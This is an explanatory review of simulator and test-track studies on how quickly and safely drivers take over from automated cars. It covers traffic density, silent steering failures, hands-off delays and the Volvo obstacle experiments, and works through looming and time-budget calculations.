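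Other features of the experiment made the task easier than a real takeover. The participants were young, knew they would have to reproduce the scene, were not holding anything, and did not have to steer. No car was in the blind spot at the start or end of a clip. Lu and colleagues think their results may underestimate the time a driver needs.

People were also poor judges of their own awareness. Those who said they had had enough time were not significantly more accurate than those who said they hadn't. In a pilot study, seven people watched similar clips and pressed a key when they felt ready to take over safely. They generally considered 12 seconds enough, but many real drivers would have to act well before they felt ready.

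Drivers who actually had to take over in a simulator also needed several seconds to detect hazards. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, Samuel and colleagues (2016) returned control to drivers 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard, a place where danger might emerge. According to Lu and colleagues' account of the study, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a possible pedestrian hazard as accurately as people who had been driving all along. In another simulator experiment, people who had been playing a game on a tablet looked at 29% of the latent hazards with 4 seconds of warning and 47% with 6 seconds.

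A car might be able to estimate how far this process has got. *Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness in automated driving*, a follow-up by Lu and colleagues, presents a model that predicts a driver's awareness from the time since the transition, and proposes counting the driver's eye fixations per second as a live measure. The 2017 data give some reason for caution, because how often participants glanced at the mirrors did not correlate significantly with how well they rebuilt the scene. However, only 21 people had usable eye-tracking data, so the study could have missed a modest relationship.

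### A gap, but with cars on either side of it

Körber and colleagues tested 72 drivers in a Munich simulator. Half were roughly in their twenties and half were in their sixties or seventies. The automated car was travelling at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway when a tone sounded and a stopped vehicle appeared 7 seconds ahead. The neighbouring lanes held either no cars, 10 per kilometre or 20 per kilometre. The automated car was always beside the middle of a gap, so the driver could change lane.

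Liang and colleagues list an average takeover time of 2.58 seconds for young drivers with no other task on an empty road, which they label "low" density. The average rose to 3.32 seconds with 10 cars per kilometre and 3.52 seconds with 20. For older drivers with no other task, it rose from 2.41 seconds on the empty road to 3.41 seconds at both traffic densities.

Drivers got their hands on the wheel just as quickly in traffic, so the extra second probably went into looking and deciding. That could mean they were carefully checking the next lane, but the takeovers also became more dangerous. The average minimum time to collision fell from 2.8 seconds on the empty road to 1.7 seconds with 10 cars per kilometre and 1.6 with 20. At both traffic densities, drivers crashed in more than about one takeover in ten, significantly more often than on the empty road.

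Raising the density from 10 to 20 cars per kilometre did not significantly change any of these results. Perhaps most of the delay comes from having to check the next lane at all, rather than from the number of cars in it. Half of the drivers also played Twenty Questions with the experimenter, to imitate a hands-free phone call. Unlike the presence of traffic, the game had no significant overall effect on their takeovers.

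These results come from a single experiment, which the team published in two 2016 papers, one about age and one about traffic density. The task was easier in one respect than the lane change described above, because the surrounding cars drove at the same speed as the automated car. At the moment of the request, drivers had to find a gap but did not have to judge closing speed.

### Both lanes blocked

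Two years earlier, Radlmayr, Gold and colleagues had tested a harder case in *How Traffic Situations and Non-Driving Related Tasks Affect the Take-Over Quality*. Forty-eight BMW employees drove in a moving-base simulator at up to 120 km/h. One group of 16 drove by hand while doing a memory task. The other two groups used an automated car, one doing the same memory task and the other a visual search task. All the drivers, including those driving by hand, heard a tone 7 seconds before reaching a crash site.

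Each driver came upon four crash sites. In one, the crash blocked the middle lane and traffic filled the lanes on both sides, so at first the driver could only brake. Another had the same lane blocked but no other traffic. Comparing these two shows the effect of the traffic.

| Crash in the middle lane | By hand, memory task | Automated, memory task | Automated, visual search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average takeover time, no traffic | 1.87 s | 2.41 s | 2.21 s |
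| Average takeover time, traffic | 2.32 s | 2.92 s | 2.71 s |
| Smallest time to collision, no traffic | 3.45 s | 3.35 s | 2.64 s |
| Smallest time to collision, traffic (crashes excluded) | 1.99 s | 1.50 s | 1.40 s |
| Peak braking, no traffic | 3.2 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² | 3.9 m/s² |
| Peak braking, traffic | 9.5 m/s² | 8.2 m/s² | 8.2 m/s² |
| Drivers who crashed in traffic | 4 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

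Traffic added about half a second in every group. It also led to 15 crashes among the 48 drivers, compared with four in the other three situations combined. A quarter of the people driving by hand crashed too, so the situation was difficult even without automation. All three groups drove the same track, so practice may explain part of the difference between situations if the traffic situation came early in the drive.

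Drivers doing the visual search crashed significantly more often than the others, though with 16 people per group the result (p = 0.04) is fragile. Drivers doing the memory task were free to look at the road, but they took over no faster than drivers who had been looking at a screen. Radlmayr and colleagues conclude that looking at the road does not guarantee better situation awareness. A driver monitoring system that tracks only the eyes could therefore rate a preoccupied driver as ready.

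### Does traffic slow drivers down or speed them up?

Zhang and colleagues also found that traffic delays drivers, by an average of 0.49 seconds when they compared conditions within the same experiments. They had five or fewer studies for this comparison, and Radlmayr's may well be one of them, so the close match with the table is weaker confirmation than it seems. Across all the experiments they collected, average takeover time was 2.93 seconds when drivers had to take other road users into account and 2.67 seconds when they didn't. Drivers who had to consider other road users were still slower in the model that also accounted for urgency.

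In a later meta-analysis of 51 studies, by contrast, takeover times were 10.8% shorter in heavy traffic than in free-flowing traffic, which would cut about 0.3 seconds from a typical takeover. The proposed reason is that drivers pay more attention when the road is busy.

Differences in measurement could account for some of this. In Körber's experiment, traffic delayed the first deliberate input but had no effect on when drivers touched the wheel. An analysis that mixed the two measures would make the delay look smaller, but it wouldn't make drivers appear to respond faster in traffic. When timing starts also matters. In experiments without a takeover request, it starts when the danger becomes visible, and a driver already watching the brake lights ahead could respond quickly.

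The scenarios probably explain more. Zhang and colleagues recorded whether other road users affected the driver's choice of what to do, while the 51-study analysis used traffic volume. These measures can differ because a single car in the next lane can rule out a swerve, while many cars elsewhere on a motorway may not change the right response. Heavy traffic may also leave braking as the only option, and drivers in the 2013 Munich experiment braked sooner than they steered. So traffic could shorten the average time to first input across many experiments even though it delays a driver who needs to find a gap.

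Urgency is a less convincing explanation. It would make drivers faster in heavy traffic if researchers had staged most of their emergencies there, but in Zhang and colleagues' data, urgent situations were only slightly more likely to involve other road users (a correlation of 0.10). The 51-study analysis links urgent requests to takeover times that are 36.7% *longer*, which contradicts Zhang and colleagues and most of the experiments on time budgets. This suggests that some of the analysis's estimates reflect other differences between the studies.

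Comparisons across studies can mix the effect of traffic with the effects of other differences between experiments. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021), a review of 36 simulator studies, found shorter takeover times and fewer crashes in simpler experiments. But those experiments also tended to use basic simulators and give drivers no other task, so we can't tell from this grouping how much the traffic contributed.

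Comparisons within experiments are the better evidence for drivers who need to move into the next lane, and they show a delay of roughly half a second to a second. Heavier traffic may still make some drivers more alert before anything goes wrong, especially at Level 2, where they are supposed to be watching, but that would not necessarily make their takeovers safer. In the 51-study analysis, shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes.

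### First input and correct input

Drivers in the 2013 Munich experiment who had 5 seconds of warning made their first deliberate input after 2.1 seconds on average and scanned their mirrors after about 3 seconds on average. These group averages don't prove that any particular driver acted before looking, but they fit the finding that few drivers checked over their shoulder. Even Lu's attentive viewers needed about 3 seconds to work out which lanes the other cars were in, and much longer to judge the cars' distances and speeds.

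Slow first inputs alone don't easily explain the crashes in Radlmayr's experiment. Drivers in the visual search group first braked or steered after 2.7 seconds on average, nearly two seconds before the 4.6-second deadline for a firm stop, yet half of them crashed. Some of the eight who crashed may have been much slower than average, but others must have started in time and then braked too gently at first or steered towards a full lane.

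Braking before looking is often sensible, but it changes which gaps are available. In Körber's denser traffic, the nearest car behind in the next lane was about 25 metres back and moving at the same speed. After two seconds of firm braking, the driver's car is down to about 70 km/h, and the other car is 11 metres back, closing at 50 km/h, and will draw level in less than a second. The gap that was there at the request has moved ahead, and the driver has to find another among cars that are now much faster than their own.

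Takeover time does not capture any of this, because it ends at the first deliberate input. A driver who steers towards an occupied lane after 2 seconds therefore has a better takeover time than one who checks the mirror, sees the car and brakes after 3 seconds.

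## Failures the car does not announce: simulator experiments from 2019 to 2026

Most drivers in the experiments above heard a tone or saw an icon when they needed to look up. Researchers have also staged silent failures, which drivers had to notice on their own, though many participants knew that failures were coming.

### Twelve failures in two short drives

Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, put 30 drivers in a moving-base simulator at the University of Leeds. (NDRTs are non-driving related tasks.) The car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 70 mph while the drivers kept their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals. In each of two drives lasting about 12 minutes, the automation switched itself off six times, three times on straight road and three times in a bend. When it did, there was no sound, but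 the steering shifted by 0.2 degrees at the wheel, which made the car drift slightly, and an icon on the dashboard changed. The researchers chose a steering shift that would be hard to detect, especially for drivers who were looking away.

In one drive, participants read aloud words on roadside signs, so they had to keep watching the road. In the other, they also repeatedly searched a grid of arrows on a touchscreen in the centre console for the one pointing up, trying to beat a score.

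The drivers eventually took over after all 360 failures, with mean takeover times of 1.49 seconds in one drive and 2.18 seconds in the other. Louw and colleagues report the shorter time for the drive with the touchscreen arrows task, but they say in the same sentence, and again in the abstract and conclusions, that the task slowed drivers down. The two numbers were almost certainly swapped. If so, the task delayed takeover by about 0.7 seconds, or 22 metres at 70 mph.

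Drivers took an average of 2.41 seconds to respond on straight road and 1.52 seconds in bends. In a bend, a car that stops following the road soon points visibly the wrong way, while on a straight it stays almost parallel to the lane. The 2.41 may be a misprint for 2.14, which would still make drivers slower on straight road. Each driver had as many failures in bends as on straights, so the midpoint of these two averages should equal the midpoint of the averages for the two drives, which is 1.84 seconds. With 2.14, it would be 1.83.

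The centre of the car crossed into another lane in 50 of the 356 failures with usable data. Thirty-five of these crossings happened in the drive with the arrows and 15 in the drive without them. Thirty-two happened on bends, even though drivers responded sooner there. Steering a car back onto a curved path takes more effort than holding it on a straight one, so the quicker response did not make up for the harder correction.

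The eye-tracking data help explain the delay. In the 10 seconds before a failure, 75% of drivers' fixations were on the road when they had only the signs to read, and 34% when they also had the arrows. After a failure, many drivers looked down. In the drive without the arrows, the share of fixations on the dashboard display and steering wheel rose from 19% to 33% in the first two seconds, while the share on the road fell to 64%. Apparently they had sensed something odd and wanted to check whether the automation was still on.

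In this experiment the icon correctly showed drivers whether the automation was active. But a car that has failed to detect a stopped lorry will still show its automation as active, so a driver who checked the icon would lose time and be reassured when they should be braking.

### Why these times are a best case

Takeover times of 1.5 to 2.2 seconds are surprisingly short for failures without a warning. Zhang and colleagues' average was longer, at 2.72 seconds, even though it came mostly from drivers who received a takeover request.

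Drivers most likely responded quickly because they expected the failures. The written instructions told them that the automation would fail and that a change in the car's speed or position would be the only warning. Failures then occurred every one to three minutes. Drivers' times also fell quickly, from 2.21 seconds for the first failure in a set of three to 1.71 for the second and 1.57 for the third.

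Researchers still tell participants to expect failures. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a simulated Level 2 car steered towards a motorcycle without warning, but participants already knew that the system might cause a collision and that they would need to intervene. An ordinary car owner has much less reason to be suspicious, and may also wait to see whether the automation is malfunctioning, as Louw and colleagues point out. They add that real danger might make people more alert than a simulator does, and that cars that require hands on the wheel keep drivers more involved. These two effects seem unlikely to outweigh the effect of telling participants about failures in advance.

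### Slow drifts and sudden ones

In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) measured how drivers' responses changed with the severity of a steering failure. Twenty staff and students at Leeds, aged 20 to 32, supervised a simulated car as it followed a bend at 18 mph on a road 3 metres wide. During each trial the car began to turn slightly too much or too little, and if nobody acted it would reach the edge of the road in 2.2 to 19.5 seconds. Participants kept their hands loosely on the wheel and pulled a paddle behind it to take over.

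The time until the car would cross the edge is called the time to lane crossing, and it serves as the time budget for a steering failure. Call it *F* at the moment of the failure and *T* at the moment the driver takes over, so that the takeover time is *F* − *T*. For drivers with no other task, the average fitted the line

*T* = 0.33 + 0.36*F*,

which makes the takeover time 0.64*F* − 0.33. Each additional second of budget made drivers 0.64 seconds slower and left them 0.36 seconds more in which to correct the car. The table applies the formula to three of the failures that participants experienced repeatedly.

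| Time to lane crossing at the failure | Average takeover time | Time left at takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s |
| 7.1 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s |

Drivers take longer to notice a small steering error because they can't see the error itself, only its effect on the car's path. In the 2.2-second failure, the car was about 0.3 metres off course and moving outwards at 0.7 metres per second when the average driver took over, according to a rough estimate based on the car's speed and the size of the steering error. The same method gives about 0.6 metres and 0.3 metres per second for the 7.1-second failure. The average driver noticed this failure much later but still had more time left, because the car was approaching the edge more slowly.

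Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers accumulate evidence, so that a small error watched for a long time prompts the same response as a large error watched briefly. *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* (Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen, Forcolin and colleagues, 2019) provides similar evidence for braking. It studied adaptive cruise control that failed without warning. According to Mole and colleagues, drivers reacted more slowly than when driving manually, and more slowly still when the failure was less critical.

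Two kinds of computer model reproduced that delay. In one, drivers supervising the automation accumulate evidence of looming more slowly than drivers in manual control. In the other, supervising drivers respond only to looming beyond what they would expect if the car were working normally. If real drivers do this, they will tend to wait until the point where the car usually brakes before suspecting a failure.

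### From a slow test track to a motorway bend

Participants in Mole's experiment left the road in only 9 of about 3,600 trials. They had ideal conditions for supervising, with no traffic, few visual distractions and a failure in every trial. To estimate what would happen on faster roads, Mole and colleagues considered a car that stops steering in a bend and goes straight on.

If the bend has radius *R* and the car is travelling at speed *v*, the car moves away from the centre of its lane by about *v*²*t*²/(2*R*) in time *t*. In a lane of width *w*, its centre therefore crosses the line after

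*t* = √(*wR*)/*v*.

With a lane 3.65 metres wide, that gives 2.7 seconds in a motorway bend of 2,000 metres radius at 70 mph, and 1.6 seconds in a rural bend of 500 metres radius at 60 mph. The outer wheels of a car 1.8 metres wide reach the line sooner, after about 1.9 seconds on the motorway and 1.1 seconds on the rural road.

Mole and colleagues counted a takeover as too late if the car's centre was less than half a second from the line. For a failure with a 2-second budget, their model predicts that 1.3% of takeovers would be too late for undistracted drivers, and 4.4% for drivers who are also listening for target letters and counting them. The task reduced the average time left by only about 0.1 seconds, but it also seemed to make responses more variable, and at short budgets small changes push many more drivers past the limit. Drivers doing the task also steered about 12% less in their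 first correction than undistracted drivers with the same time left.

These percentages come from people who were expecting a failure. To allow for surprise, Mole and colleagues added one second, roughly how much longer a first takeover takes than a later one in experiments with takeover requests. With that second added, the car left its lane in more than three-quarters of failures in the two bends. The result depends heavily on the added second and on a model built from driving at 18 mph. In Louw's experiment, drivers took only half a second longer with the first silent failure than with the next, though they had been forewarned. The three-quarters figure is too speculative to be a forecast, but it shows how little time drivers have to spare in a bend at speed.

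Choosing better drivers would solve only part of the problem, because about 61% of the variation in the time left came from the same person responding differently from trial to trial, and about 35% came from differences between people.

### Eyes on a phone, hands on the knees

A driver looking at a phone can't gather any visual evidence of a failure. In *Silent failure detection in partial automation as a function of visual attentiveness* (Schwarz, Gaspar and colleagues, 2023), people dealt with emails on a phone while a simulated Level 2 car drove them through congested motorway traffic. The car then failed silently with a hazard ahead. The three drivers who took longest to look up all collided before they could take control.

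Schwarz and colleagues grouped drivers' glances into four patterns and used them to simulate how soon each driver would next look at the road, given what they were doing just before the failure. The actual times fell within the simulated ranges. This fits the idea that the failure did not draw drivers' eyes to the road, and that they looked up when they would have done so anyway. If a driver looks at a phone for four seconds at a time and a lorry comes into view at a random moment during one of those glances, the driver will look up two seconds later on average. A car at 70 mph travels 63 metres in that time, and 125 metres in the worst case of four seconds. The driver then still has to understand the situation and respond.

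Drivers who are watching the road can lose time too, if their hands are in their laps. Researchers in Ingolstadt, Germany, measured this delay in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023). In earlier road tests, they had found that cars using Volkswagen's Travel Assist and Tesla's Autopilot could drift into the oncoming lane in tight bends. A UN regulation limits the sideways acceleration that such systems may use to 3 m/s². Taking a bend of radius *R* at speed *v* requires a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*R*, so a car reaches the limit at about 86 km/h in a bend of 190 metres radius.

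The researchers recreated the problem in a moving-base simulator with 32 drivers. The car handled almost 9 kilometres of country road without a fault, then ran wide in a 190-metre bend with another car coming the other way. One driver had been steering manually throughout, and the other 31 all crossed into the oncoming lane.

Twenty-nine of those 31 had their hands on or between their knees, since the simulated car, like many real ones, allowed them to let go of the wheel for up to 15 seconds. The researchers divided the response into three parts, starting when the front left tyre reached the centre line:

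- deciding to act, until the hands first moved: 0.37 seconds
- bringing the hands to the wheel and starting to steer: 0.44 seconds
- turning the wheel to its furthest point: 0.65 seconds

On average, the cars spent 1.91 seconds in the oncoming lane and travelled 40 metres there. The oncoming car was 2.75 seconds away when they crossed the line, so the average driver got back with about 0.8 seconds to spare. The hand movement alone took 0.44 seconds, in which the car travelled about 9 metres. This delay also matters in court, because accident investigators use reaction times measured in manual driving. The researchers propose a steering reaction time of 1.18 to 1.74 seconds for drivers using partial automation, instead of the usual 0.6 to 1.2 seconds.

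The 0.37 seconds exclude the time the car took to drift from the middle of its lane to the line, so they are not the time drivers needed to notice the fault. In a questionnaire, all the drivers said they had realised they needed to act when the car was close to the line or crossing it. Some may have seen the drift earlier and expected the car to correct itself, since drivers sometimes fail to act even on a hazard they can plainly see. The car displayed a warning and sounded an alarm only 0.35 seconds after crossing the line, too late to help.

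Half of the drivers had experience with driver assistance and had read a description of the system's limits based on real owner's manuals, but they reacted no faster than the others. Such delays could become more common because, as Hussain, Large and Harvey note, recent legislation is starting to relax the requirement to keep hands on the wheel in Level 2 cars.

The Ingolstadt drivers also faced a fault that called for an unfamiliar correction, pressing the accelerator. When a vehicle turned off the road, the car mistook it for an obstacle and made an emergency stop with a lorry following. This time there was an immediate warning, but it was false. Only 7 of the 32 drivers pressed the accelerator before the car came to a standstill. Another 7 pressed the brake, 9 put a foot on the accelerator without pressing it, and 9 did not move their right foot. Reading the manual's instructions made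 no significant difference here either.

### Showing drivers what the car has detected

A car can't warn the driver about a pedestrian it has missed, but it can show which objects it has detected so that the driver can notice what is missing. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this with 48 drivers in a moving-base simulator. One group saw coloured boxes drawn over the road scene around every object the car had detected. Another saw a green line marking the path the car planned to take over the next 3 to 5 seconds. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Half of each group drove by day and half at night.

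The drivers met six silent failures on city streets, involving hazards such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an advertising board or a parked car pulling out. Depending on the display, Wang and colleagues either left out the box that should have surrounded the hazard or drew the car's planned path straight into it.

Drivers who saw the boxes rated their situation awareness 0.61 points higher than drivers with no display, on a questionnaire where scores ranged from 2.3 to 7. Ratings with the boxes and planned path together were 0.45 points lower than with boxes alone, perhaps because drivers had too much to look at. The planned path mainly increased trust, which is a doubtful benefit when the car is about to hit someone. Trust rose by 15.5 points with the path alone and 20.8 points with the path and boxes together, on a scale where scores ranged from 0 to 91.

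The displays' effect on safety is less clear. Drivers took over in 186 of 218 recorded failures, and the type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they did. Wang and colleagues found an indirect link: the displays were associated with higher awareness, which was associated with successful takeovers. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, so a successful takeover may have raised the rating. With only 12 people per display, the experiment could also have missed a moderate direct benefit.

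The criterion for a "successful" takeover was also lenient. The simulator paused as soon as the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than 10%, so nobody had to complete the manoeuvre. On average, it paused 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. To stop in time from 50 km/h, a driver must already be braking firmly about 1.0 second before the car would otherwise hit something, which would leave almost no time to spare.

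Darkness affected takeovers far more than the displays did. At night, the odds of a takeover were about one-fifteenth of the daytime odds, and drivers acted about 0.6 seconds later. Wang and colleagues report lower awareness at night than by day in their table of results, but higher awareness at night in their discussion.

A display might help with a hazard that the car has not detected, but the driver must still see the pedestrian, notice that there is no box, and realise that the car is not going to brake. A planned path running through the pedestrian is probably easier to spot than a missing box, though it did not directly improve takeovers in this experiment. Neither cue helps someone who is reading emails. The participants had practised with their display and experienced one silent failure before the experiment began. In daily use, drivers might notice many missing boxes that led to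 nothing and learn to ignore them.

The status displays in current cars can also mislead drivers. In *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026), an analysis of production lane-keeping systems, the status read "detected" while confidence in the system's perception was low for an average of 216 seconds per driving hour. The driver was not in control of the steering for 48 of those seconds. Most of them presumably passed without incident, but a driver who sensed a drift and checked the display would still have seen "detected".

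## Drivers who looked at the obstacle and still hit it: the Volvo test-track experiments

Drivers can fail to act on a hazard even when they are looking at it. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars asked 106 drivers to supervise a self-driving car on a closed test track in Sweden. The car drove almost perfectly for half an hour, then came upon an obstacle in its lane. In the two experiments where the car did not respond to the obstacle, 21 of 76 drivers hit it while looking at it.

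### Half an hour behind a lead car

The drivers were all Volvo employees, though none developed automated driving or worked as test drivers. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 with two experimenters on board, one of them a safety driver. The car followed a robot-controlled lead car around a rural-road track at 70 km/h, slowing to about 50 km/h in some bends. There was no other traffic.

After 30 minutes the lead car suddenly swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. The test car was then about 60 metres, or 3 seconds, from the obstacle. Drivers could also have seen the obstacle earlier, from a crest about 11 seconds before they reached it, but the lead car blocked their view again from about 8 seconds before.

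Three seconds is short but enough for a driver who is already watching. At 70 km/h, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs 27 metres to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 1.4 seconds, so a driver had about 1.6 seconds after the lead car swerved to start braking. Moving 2 metres sideways takes about a second, which left about 2 seconds to start steering.

Victor and colleagues changed the instructions and reminders between experiments. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later reported the number of crashes in each group.

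| Experiment | Drivers | Preparation | Reminders during the drive | Drivers who hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Short instruction to supervise | None | None (the car braked) |
| 2 | 16 | Two-page manual on the system's limits | Watch the road | 5 |
| 3, hands free | 30 | Classroom training | Watch the road | 7 |
| 3, hands on wheel | 30 | Classroom training | Watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 |

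In the first experiment, the researchers called the car "self-driving" but asked drivers to supervise it, with their hands off the wheel. Eleven of the 30 looked away from the road or closed their eyes for more than 8 seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car began braking 2 seconds before it would have hit the obstacle, and only one driver had started steering by then.

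In the second experiment, the car displayed a message when a driver looked away for more than 3.4 seconds, and slowed gently if the driver ignored it. These reminders prevented the longest lapses in attention, and no driver looked away for as long as 8 seconds. Yet 5 of the 16 drivers hit the rubbish bag, and all five had been looking at the road ahead throughout the last 5 seconds.

These drivers had already seen the automation go wrong halfway through the drive, when the car drifted into the lane to its left. Six of the 16 did nothing, and the car steered itself back after 8 to 18 seconds. Those six may have learned that the car makes mistakes, or that it corrects them without help.

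For the third experiment, the researchers gave drivers classroom training about a week beforehand, with videos of what to do, and told them explicitly that the car would not brake for certain obstacles. Sixteen of 60 drivers (27%) crashed, compared with 31% in the second experiment. The second experiment was too small to show whether the training helped a little, but the training clearly didn't solve the problem.

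### What the drivers did in the last few seconds

Pipkorn and colleagues went through the video of the 76 drivers frame by frame. They noted when each driver first looked surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked, and recorded how long before the car reached the obstacle each of these happened.

The median driver showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before the obstacle but did not steer until about 1.5 seconds before it. Some of that wait was reasonable, because the lead car hid the obstacle for about five seconds of it. Drivers who crashed tended to do everything later. A third of them never touched the wheel, almost half never began to steer, and none braked. All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last 2 seconds.

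After the event, drivers rated how much they had trusted the car to handle it, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the table, the comparison of high and low ratings covers both experiments. The other rows cover only the 60 drivers in the third experiment, where the researchers divided drivers equally between the conditions.

| Group | Crashed | Median first surprise, before the obstacle | Median start of steering, before the obstacle |
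|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 0 of 26 | 7.3 s | 1.9 s |
| High trust | 21 of 46 | 7.6 s | 1.1 s |
| Hands free | 7 of 30 | 7.6 s | 1.6 s |
| Hands required on the wheel | 9 of 30 | 7.5 s | 1.3 s |
| Inflatable car | 8 of 30 | 8.5 s | no significant difference |
| Rubbish bag | 8 of 30 | 6.5 s | no significant difference |

Drivers with high and low trust showed surprise at about the same time, but those with high trust began steering 0.8 seconds later, during which a car at 70 km/h travels 16 metres. The median steering start was 1.1 seconds before the obstacle, barely more than the one second that a 2-metre swerve takes.

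In interviews after the drive, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act. One who hit the bag said, "I thought the car would steer away from the bag". Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch, in which the driver sees the hazard but expects the automation to deal with it. The expectation had some basis, because the car had followed the lead car for half an hour and the lead car had just gone round the obstacle.

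The trust ratings are weaker evidence than the perfect split between 21 crashes and none suggests. Drivers gave them after the event, when they already knew whether they had steered. A driver who had just done nothing while the car hit a bag might well have explained this by saying they had trusted the car. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association, not as proof that trust caused the crashes.

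Inattention earlier in the drive may also have played a part. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the previous half hour. Just before the obstacle first came into view at the crest, about 70% of the drivers who crashed were looking ahead, compared with 86% of the others. Some of the drivers who crashed may have missed that first glimpse, and so had less reason to be wary when the lead car swerved.

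### Why holding the wheel made no difference

Many carmakers rely on sensors in the steering wheel to check that the driver is ready. In the third experiment, 9 of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who didn't have to. Those who had to hold the wheel also steered no sooner than the others. With groups this small, the results are compatible with a crash rate anywhere from about 16 percentage points lower to 29 points higher for drivers holding the wheel, so the experiment could have failed to detect a useful benefit.

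By contrast, drivers in the Ingolstadt simulator study lost time bringing their hands to the wheel. The two results are compatible, because having hands on the wheel saves time once a driver has decided to act but does little for a driver who is waiting for the car to act. It may help more when the steering fails, because the driver can feel the wheel turn the wrong way. Pipkorn and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to failures of that kind.

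### Asking the driver to take over before the same obstacle

In a later experiment on the same track, the car asked drivers to take over before the lead car swerved, and nobody crashed. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, tested 48 Volvo employees. Thirty-three rode in a car that seemed to drive itself, but a hidden driver in the back controlled it. They did not have to supervise and could use a phone or tablet. The request came 18 seconds before the inflatable car for 16 of them and 9 seconds before it for the other 17. The remaining 15 used only adaptive cruise control, steered for themselves and received no request.

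To take over, drivers had to press two buttons on the steering wheel together for 0.6 seconds. On average, they had a hand on the wheel 2.7 seconds after the request. They switched the automation off after an average of 4.4 seconds with the later request and 5.0 seconds with the earlier one. With 9 seconds of warning, the average driver was therefore in control only about 1.6 seconds before the lead car swerved.

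Drivers with the earlier request made the gentlest avoidance manoeuvres, with an average peak sideways acceleration of 1.5 m/s². The average was 2.1 m/s² with adaptive cruise control and 2.5 m/s² with the later request. None of these is close to the limit of the tyres on a dry road.

Drivers who had been free to look at a phone thus did better than drivers who had spent half an hour supervising. In her doctoral thesis, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, Pipkorn (2022) attributes this to the clarity of the request, which left drivers in no doubt that they had to deal with whatever came next. The request was also more than a warning, because by the time the obstacle appeared, the automation was off and a voice had told them to drive.

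All 15 drivers with adaptive cruise control avoided the obstacle without any warning, which makes it harder to credit the request alone. If each had had the same 27% risk of crashing as the trained drivers in the third Volvo experiment, the chance of no crashes among them would have been about 1%. The main difference between them and the supervising drivers was that they had been steering all along, so they had no reason to expect the car to steer around anything. This is consistent with the idea that drivers crash because they expect the car to avoid the obstacle, but also with the simpler explanation that steering keeps drivers alert and their hands busy.

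### How quickly an obstacle appears to grow

A driver can know that an obstacle is there without knowing that the car is about to hit it. Much of the visual evidence that a collision is coming comes from looming, the growth of the obstacle's image as the car approaches.

An object of width *W* at distance *d* takes up an angle of about *W*/*d* in the driver's view, measured in radians. If the car approaches at speed *v*, that angle grows at a rate of about

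*Wv*/*d*².

Halving the distance to the object makes its image grow four times as fast, so the image hardly seems to grow while the object is far away and then swells rapidly.

Suppose a driver notices the growth once it reaches 0.003 radians per second, or about a sixth of a degree. For a stationary car 1.8 metres wide, approached at 70 mph, that happens at

*d* = √(1.8 × 31.3 / 0.003) ≈ 137 m,

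which is 4.4 seconds away. A driver braking at 7 m/s² has to start 2.2 seconds before the obstacle, so about 2.1 seconds remain in which to understand the situation and get a foot on the brake. That is less than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds.

The answer depends on the obstacle's width and on the threshold of 0.003, which is an assumption. A driver who needs twice that rate would notice the growth at 97 metres, with 0.9 seconds to spare. At the original threshold, a motorcycle 0.8 metres wide would leave 0.7 seconds to spare, and a lorry 2.5 metres wide would leave 2.9 seconds. Drivers can also recognise a stopped car from its hazard lights or a queue beyond it before its image visibly grows.

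On the Volvo track, difficulty seeing the obstacle's image grow can't have been the main problem. The inflatable car's image was already growing at nearly 0.01 radians per second when the lead car revealed it at 60 metres, about three times the assumed threshold for noticing growth. A rubbish bag half a metre wide would have been just under the threshold at that distance. Drivers showed surprise 2 seconds earlier for the inflatable car, as expected with a bigger object, but exactly as many hit it as hit the bag.

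### Waiting for the car to brake

A stationary queue also looms when the car brakes normally for it, because the car is still getting closer. A driver who trusts the automation therefore has to notice that the queue's image is growing faster than usual.

That extra growth appears late. The car in the earlier example normally brakes at 3.5 m/s² from 70 mph, starting 140 metres from the same 1.8-metre-wide obstacle, but this time it fails to brake. The table gives the growth in thousandths of a radian per second.

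| Time left before impact | Growth the driver sees | Growth if the car had braked normally | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 s | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 3.5 s | 4.8 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| 2.5 s | 9.4 | 6.1 | 3.3 |

If a driver reacts only when the difference reaches 3 thousandths, the reaction begins about 2.5 seconds before impact. To avoid the crash, the driver has to start braking firmly within another 0.3 seconds, and hardly anyone can get from a first suspicion to the brake pedal that quickly. A driver who expected no help would have noticed the looming almost two seconds sooner.

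This is only an illustration, and it leaves out a useful cue, the feel of braking. A driver may notice the missing deceleration before anything looks wrong.

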